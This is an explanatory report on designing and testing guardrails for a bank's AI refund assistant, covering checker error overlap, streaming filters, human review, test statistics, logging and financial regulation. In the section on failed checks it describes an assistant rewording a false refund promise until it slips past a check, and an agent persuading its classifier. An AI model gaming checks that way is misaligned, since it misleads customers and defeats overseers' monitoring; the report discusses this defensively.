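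Knowing how often pairs of models fail together isn't enough to predict how often a whole group will. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. A bank with several checks should therefore count the violations that all of them miss.

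A majority vote also doesn't remove errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so it may grow as models improve.

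Shared errors also explain why relying on a cheap judge's confident verdicts reduces accuracy so little. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a stronger judge would have made most of the same mistakes.

More encouragingly, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%. Even 16% could be well above chance, however. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all the errors either model makes, two independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%.

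In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

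A clearer reason not to let the assistant's own model be its only judge comes from a test on medical images. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even though nothing identified the source of the answers.

A check that uses different evidence is a better addition than another model reading the same text. In a simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, which used invented detection rates, text classifiers stopped no unauthorised retrieval, while document permissions stopped 98% of it. At the bank, adding three lines of code that read the date of the last refund helps more than adding a third model judge that doesn't have that date.

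### What to do when a check fails an answer

The bank can block an answer, redact part of it, escalate it or have the model rewrite it. Blocking is simplest and suits forbidden tool calls. Redaction suits personal data, which AWS lets a firm replace with tags such as [NAME-1]. Deleting other words can change what a sentence means.

Rewriting suits errors that a known fact can correct. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that her fee qualifies for a refund, the application can send the model the date of her last refund and ask for a new answer. Telling the model only that its answer failed is riskier, because the model may reword the answer until it passes the check. "Your fee qualifies" might become "You should see the $35 back soon", which makes the same false promise less directly.

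Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose every rewrite is still wrong and the check misses 20% of bad answers, independently each time. The chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. At a miss rate of 1.8%, it is about 9%. If the bank later trains its assistant on the answers that passed, the assistant will keep using the wording that evaded the check.

The bank can allow one or two rewrites, then either escalate or send a sentence written by staff. It can also base the final verdict on a check whose feedback the model hasn't received. Anthropic's system returns the reason for a refusal and lets the agent look for a safer approach, but hands control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. It also hides the agent's own messages from the classifier, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. Including those messages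 and the results of tool calls made the classifier less accurate.

Refusing a payment doesn't withdraw a reply that has already promised it, so the application should also hold the reply until it has the outcome of the tool call.

### Checking an answer as it appears

Chat applications often stream an answer, showing the text while the model is still writing, which leaves little time to check it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the filter holds each piece of text until it has finished scanning. In asynchronous mode, the customer receives the text immediately, and the filter stops later pieces if it finds a problem. AWS warns that asynchronous mode doesn't support masking, since the filter can't remove a card number already on the screen.

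The filter checks every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). The sentence "Your $35 fee qualifies for a refund." is 36 characters long, so in asynchronous mode the customer could read the whole false promise before the first scan ends.

LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide to gateway software, describes a safer default that makes the customer wait until the entire answer has passed a single scan. *SentGuard* (2026) takes a middle course, showing each sentence once it has passed while the model writes the next. The check can then judge complete sentences, but a condition in the next sentence can still change the meaning of one already shown.

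Other monitors are designed to recognise a bad answer early. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reached at least 95% of the performance of full-text checks after reading an average of 18% of an answer. StreamGuard, from *Predict, Don't React* (2026), estimates how harmful the likely continuations are, and one small version missed 3.5% of harmful answers. Both studies concern general harms, which often show in the opening words, but a false statement about a fee could come in the last sentence of an otherwise correct answer.

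Grounding checks also have less context when they run on partial text. The bank could stream general explanations sentence by sentence, but hold any answer that mentions the customer's own money until the whole answer has been checked. These answers are short, so most of the extra wait comes from the checks.

### When a check is unavailable

If a check crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, the system either stops the answer (failing closed) or lets it continue unchecked (failing open). API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide to another gateway, describes separate settings for customers' messages and the model's answers. Its example sets both to fail closed and gives the filter two seconds to respond.

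Failing closed blocks more answers as the number of checks grows. If five checks each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five work for 99.5% of answers. Of the bank's 100,000 daily answers, about 500 would be stopped for technical reasons, as many as there are violations. Time limits can stop more. In Ge's tests, GPT-4o-mini usually returned a verdict in just over a second, but the slowest 1% took at least 2.9 seconds in Chinese and 3.7 in English, so a two-second limit would have cut those off.

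When a check returns no verdict, the bank can decide case by case what to do. Refunds should stop, because a late refund does less harm than a wrong one. The assistant can answer a question about opening hours with only the fixed rules applied. For requests between these extremes, it can send a standard reply and offer a call back. The log should record a missing verdict as missing, because if the software records it as a pass, nobody will notice that the check has stopped working.

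### How much people catch

In the example with independent errors, the two checks block 460 violations and 1,094 good answers each day, so about seven in ten blocked answers are false alarms. If the bank sends all 1,554 to staff and each review takes three minutes, the work takes about 78 hours a day, or roughly ten full-time reviewers. The three-minute estimate may be too low. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes correcting each draft.

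People also catch less than firms tend to assume. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an AI agent's commands. Each session included one clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

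Tired human testers also added little as a second layer, catching only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Using both would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects, so a bank's trained staff might do better.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experienced reviewers too, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have taught the readers to trust the rest.

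The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and participants with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

Review can still be worthwhile when the reviewer has to work through the text. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find because nothing in the text shows that something is missing.

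The bank should therefore escalate few cases and choose those where a person can find out something the software can't, such as whether a branch employee promised a refund. The reviewer needs the account record and the reason for the escalation on the same screen. A green "passed" label from earlier checks would probably make the reviewer less careful.

### The refund through the whole stack

The customer asks the bank for a $35 refund, which the twelve-month rule forbids. The table gives one possible error for each layer to catch as the bank handles this request.

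| Layer | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | She pastes in her full card number | Software masks it before the model reads it |
| Document permissions | The search matches a confidential staff memo on goodwill payments | The memo stays out of the prompt |
| Schema | The assistant writes the amount as "thirty-five" | The application asks for a number |
| Trained classifier | The answer recommends moving her savings into a bond fund | The application removes the advice by asking for a rewrite |
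| Model judge | The answer offers to "make an exception this once" | The judge finds no such exception in the policy |
| Grounding check | The answer promises money "within three working days" | No document supports the claim |
| Logical proof | The answer treats the limit as once per calendar year | The reviewed rule requires twelve months, so the finding is Invalid |
| Policy engine | The tool call asks for $350 | The gateway denies anything above $50 |
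| Refund service | The tool call asks for $35 | The service finds the refund from seven months ago and refuses |
| Human review | She says the bank charged the fee by mistake, but the assistant treats this as an ordinary refund request | A member of staff finds the faulty charge and reverses it |

The bank would run the fixed checks and permissions on every message because they are fast enough. The proof is slow, so the bank would save it for answers about eligibility. For refunds, staff would write the replies in advance, which would make most of the checks on wording unnecessary.

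None of these layers would catch an error in the account record. Suppose the branch that paid a customer's last refund entered it as a "balance adjustment", so the record shows no refund in the past twelve months. The assistant tells her that the fee qualifies, and the judge and the grounding check both find support in the record. The solver returns Valid if the bank has added a rule saying when a fee qualifies. The gateway allows $35, the refund service finds no earlier refund, and the bank pays. A reviewer who opened the same record would approve it too. The bank could find the mistake by comparing its refund records with the branch's payment entries, but a monthly comparison would usually find it after the money has gone.

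## Testing the controls and keeping evidence for regulators

The bank can't work out how well its whole system performs by combining published miss rates, because checks tend to miss the same violations. It has to run cases with known correct outcomes through all the checks together, and keep sampling real answers after release. No standard procedure for this exists yet. According to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, lists validation among the challenges of advanced AI for which industry approaches are still evolving.

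### Violations, ordinary requests and near misses

The bank needs a separate set of expert-labelled violations for each rule, because an overall miss rate can hide a complete failure on one rule. Suppose a test contains 480 refunds above $50 and 20 pieces of investment advice. A system that stops every large refund and none of the advice has a miss rate of 4% overall and 100% on advice. The size of each set also affects how precisely the bank can estimate the miss rate. If the system misses 10 of 200 violations of one rule, the estimated miss rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 9%.

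Two people who know the policy should label each case independently, then compare their answers. If they disagree about when the twelve months begin, the bank should clarify the clause before it counts a check's result as an error. The staff who tune the checks shouldn't have access to the final test cases.

Testers measure false blocks by running ordinary business requests through the guards, and real traffic is the best source of these requests. A few hundred requests are too few for a busy service. Two of the guards in Bloomberg's study flagged none of its 649 ordinary queries, but their true false-block rate could still be almost 0.5%. At that rate, a guard would block about 460 of the bank's 99,500 good answers a day.

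Near-miss pairs test whether a check responds to the condition that matters. Both cases in a pair are identical except for one fact.

| What differs | Acceptable | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last refund | Thirteen months | Eleven months |
| Amount of the refund | $50 | $51 |
| Who asks for it | The account holder | Her son |
| What the assistant writes about bond funds | What they are | That she should buy one |

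A check that ignores the condition gives both cases in a pair the same verdict, so it gets half of them right. If the bank counts a pair only when both verdicts are correct, that check scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. The bank can add a third version of each refund case in which the account history fails to load and the right outcome is escalation.

For every case, testers should record the text the customer would receive and whether any money would move. They should also switch off one check at a time to see whether the system stops or carries on without it. Results from people trying to defeat the checks belong in a separate report because attackers, unlike ordinary customers, change their approach after each failure.

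### What a clean test can establish

Suppose the bank runs 3,000 independent tests and no violation gets through. If the true rate of violations is *p*, the probability of a clean run of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 tests with no violations, the bound is about 0.1%. A system with that violation rate would still pass every test one time in twenty. At 100,000 answers a day, passing every test is compatible with about 100 violations a day. One violation in the test would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%.

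Showing that an error rate is very low therefore requires a very large test. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent summaries without one severe error. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures.

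The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the bank writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, the versions of a question tend to succeed or fail together. Thirty versions with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent tests, by the formula given earlier for correlated judges. All 3,000 tests therefore count as only 194, and the upper bound rises to 1.5%.

Graders miss violations as well. If they miss 20% of them, finding no violations in 3,000 independent tests supports an upper bound of 0.125% on the violation rate instead of 0.1%. The bank shouldn't have one of its own model judges grade the test, because the judge would pass the same violations it misses in service.

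If testers fix the cause of a violation and rerun the same cases, a clean result is weak evidence because the fix may work only for those cases, so the bank needs to test new ones. Even the results of a new, independent and carefully graded test apply only to traffic similar to the test cases. A new type of account, for example, can bring questions unlike any that were tested.

### Sampling answers that passed

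After release, blocked answers are the easiest to review because staff already have them in a queue. Reviewing them reveals false blocks but not violations that the checks missed. In the earlier example of two independent checks, 40 of the 98,446 answers that pass each day are violations. A daily random sample of 1,000 passed answers would contain no violations on about two days out of three, but 30 days of samples would contain about 12, enough for a rough estimate of how many violations pass.

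The bank can find more violations by sampling risky answers more heavily. Suppose 10,000 of the passed answers each day concern the customer's own money, and these contain 35 of the 40 violations. A daily sample of 500 from this group would find almost two violations on average. Another 500 from the remaining 88,446 would find one about every five weeks. To estimate the total, the bank counts each violation found in the first group as 20 and each in the second as 177, because each sampled answer represents that many answers. A single violation found in the second group therefore changes the estimate a lot, but without that sample the bank could not estimate violations in most of its traffic.

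Complaints are a poor substitute. A customer who wrongly receives $35 has no reason to write in.

### After a change

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, policy and thresholds, and a change to any of them can invalidate it:

- A new version of the model may express promises in words that the old checks rarely had to handle. Vendors sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the bank should fix the version where it can.
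- An instruction in the prompt to be friendlier may lead the assistant to offer more than the policy allows.
- A change to the policy changes some of the correct verdicts, so staff must relabel the affected cases before they rerun them.
- A new blocking threshold changes which answers reach the next check, as well as both error rates.

The bank should look at every case whose outcome changed, as well as the totals, because two versions may each miss 10 of 200 violations but miss different ones. If 15 cases got worse and five got better, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. A single new failure that lets money out may justify stopping the release regardless of the statistical result.

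Next, the bank can run the new version on copies of live requests without sending its answers or making its tool calls, then release it to a small share of customers. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, also suggests that brokers test before deployment and again as models or uses change.

### What a log entry should hold

Suppose the customer complains in June about an answer from March, and the bank shortened its waiting period in April. A reviewer who doesn't know which policy applied in March would wrongly conclude that her fee qualified. A useful entry for each answer contains:

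- the time and a reference for the conversation;
- the versions of the model, prompt, policy and thresholds;
- the customer's message, and the account facts and passages that the system retrieved, as they stood at that moment;
- the model's draft and the answer that the customer received;
- each check's verdict and score, including any check that returned nothing;
- the tool call and its result;
- who overrode a verdict, when and why.

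The bank has to store the answer itself, since the same model may give a different one if staff run the request again. The bank can also use the overrides to improve its rules. If staff reverse most of the blocks from one rule, either the rule is wrong or the staff have misunderstood it.

Such a log also holds a lot of private information. European data protection law forbids firms to keep personal data longer than necessary for its purpose, while a record-keeping rule may require them to keep it for a minimum period. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may need to govern the data its systems create in prompts, outputs and logs, as well as the data it gives them.

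One compromise is to keep the text in a restricted store for a short period and the versions and verdicts for longer. But once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether a verdict was right. Replacing account numbers with a simple digital fingerprint gives little protection, because a computer can quickly calculate the fingerprint of every ten-digit number and look for a match. A fingerprint that depends on a secret key is safer.

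### Proof that a check ran

A log can prove that a model judge returned "pass" at 10:02 under version 14 of the policy. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected. The bank can also compare the number of answers with the number of verdicts. If it sent out 100,000 answers and the judge recorded 99,700 verdicts, 300 answers went unchecked.

None of this proves that the judge was right. In the earlier case of the refund entered as a "balance adjustment", every check ran properly, so the log would be complete and authentic even though the payment was wrong. To show that outcomes are correct, people have to compare a sample of them with the policy and with records the checks didn't use. An auditor should ask for the log of the particular answer and the measured miss rate of the judge version that checked it.

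### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of these duties. Stand-alone high-risk uses, which include credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt.

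Once those dates arrive, the Act will require three things that bear directly on guardrails:

- **Logging.** Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it, must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires.
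- **Oversight.** Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It specifically mentions automation bias. Deployers must assign the work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **Accuracy.** Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. It sets no general maximum error rate.

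A model that decides who gets a loan would normally fall under these duties. The refund assistant probably would not, because answering questions about fees isn't on the high-risk list. But if the bank served customers in the EU, it would have to tell them they are dealing with an AI. Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

### American banks

The main American guidance on testing banks' models doesn't cover chat assistants. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance dating from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is sound practice to validate a model, generally before its first use, to compare its outputs with real outcomes, and to monitor it afterwards. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even when the vendor withholds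 the code or data.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes deterministic rules, so it covers neither the invented bank's assistant nor its policy engine. A trained classifier that scores messages might still be a "model", although the definition was plainly written for financial estimates. The agencies expect a bank to use its own risk management to determine suitable controls for excluded systems.

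The guidance isn't enforceable either. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework in November 2026 for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm a failure could do, so a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Its "assurance" pillar covers evidence that controls continue to work, including testing, documentation and independent audit. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may address rare events that could cause material harm,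 as well as average performance. A few thousand clean tests provide the least assurance about these rare events.

The OCC's framework sets out considerations for bank examiners. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks can still use it to learn which questions an examiner may ask. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a similar set of questions, documents and risk tiers from the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks.

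### Brokers' supervision and records

Brokers have binding duties to supervise and keep records. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires written supervisory procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) reports that FINRA expects firms to adapt those procedures to the technology they use. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. An electronic archive must either prevent anyone from altering or erasing a record, or keep a complete, time-stamped trail of every change.

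FINRA's advice on AI logs is less strict than its rules. Goodwin's *FINRA's annual guidance spotlights AI* (2026) lists prompt and output logs, tracking of model versions and human validation among the suggested forms of monitoring. Many commentators read FINRA's guidance as a new duty to archive every prompt and draft. Archive Intel traces that reading to one sentence about practices that a firm "may want to consider". Its correction is more credible because it sells record-keeping services and would gain from a stricter reading. Brokers must still keep the answers that customers receive, because those count as communications.

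*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms tell FINRA they use generative AI, double the share a year earlier. FINRA's latest suggestions go further on agents and include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A broker that followed the last suggestion couldn't give its assistant a refund tool.

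### Health care

The FDA builds retesting into its control of medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Alternatively, it can ask the FDA to approve in advance a plan that describes the intended changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test each one. Changes within the approved plan need no new application. This suits software that improves regularly, but it doesn't cover an unannounced update from a model vendor that falls outside the plan.

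The HIPAA security rule requires hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, but they may choose the technology. They must keep the required documentation for six years.

### Required outcomes and required mechanisms

These regimes are most specific about records, approvals and people's ability to intervene. None of them requires a particular kind of guardrail, such as a classifier, a model judge or a proof.

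| Regime | Outcome it requires | Mechanism it prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy; effective oversight | Automatic logs, kept at least six months; a means to stop the system |
| US guidance on bank models | None that is binding | None that is binding |
| FINRA and SEC rules for brokers | Fair and balanced communications; reasonably designed supervision | Written procedures; approval of most retail communications; archives that prevent or record changes |
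| FDA rules for devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Authorisation of significant changes, or of a plan for them |
| HIPAA | Only permitted uses and disclosures | A way to record and examine activity; documentation kept for six years |

A firm can satisfy every entry in the right-hand column and still send a misleading answer, and a firm with a very low miss rate can still break the law by deleting its messages too soon.

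### Penalties and supervisory questions

Some of the clearest American cases penalised companies for not testing. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched a human lawyer's work. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers, and stop making such claims without evidence.

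In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that it had failed to test its automated lending models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The settlement also required written controls and regular testing. The case concerned lending decisions rather than generated text, but a bank would need the same kind of controls and testing for an AI assistant.

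American bank regulators have mostly asked questions so far. In June 2026 they were seeking to understand how banks use AI and were "not yet being prescriptive", according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October they were stepping up efforts to contain the risks. These regulators appear to have published no penalties for a false answer by a chat assistant. Gaps in paperwork alone may also attract less criticism than before, since new standards direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

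A bank would still need its logs if a customer brought a claim. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The passenger had kept a screenshot of the answer. The correct policy was on another page of the website, but the tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
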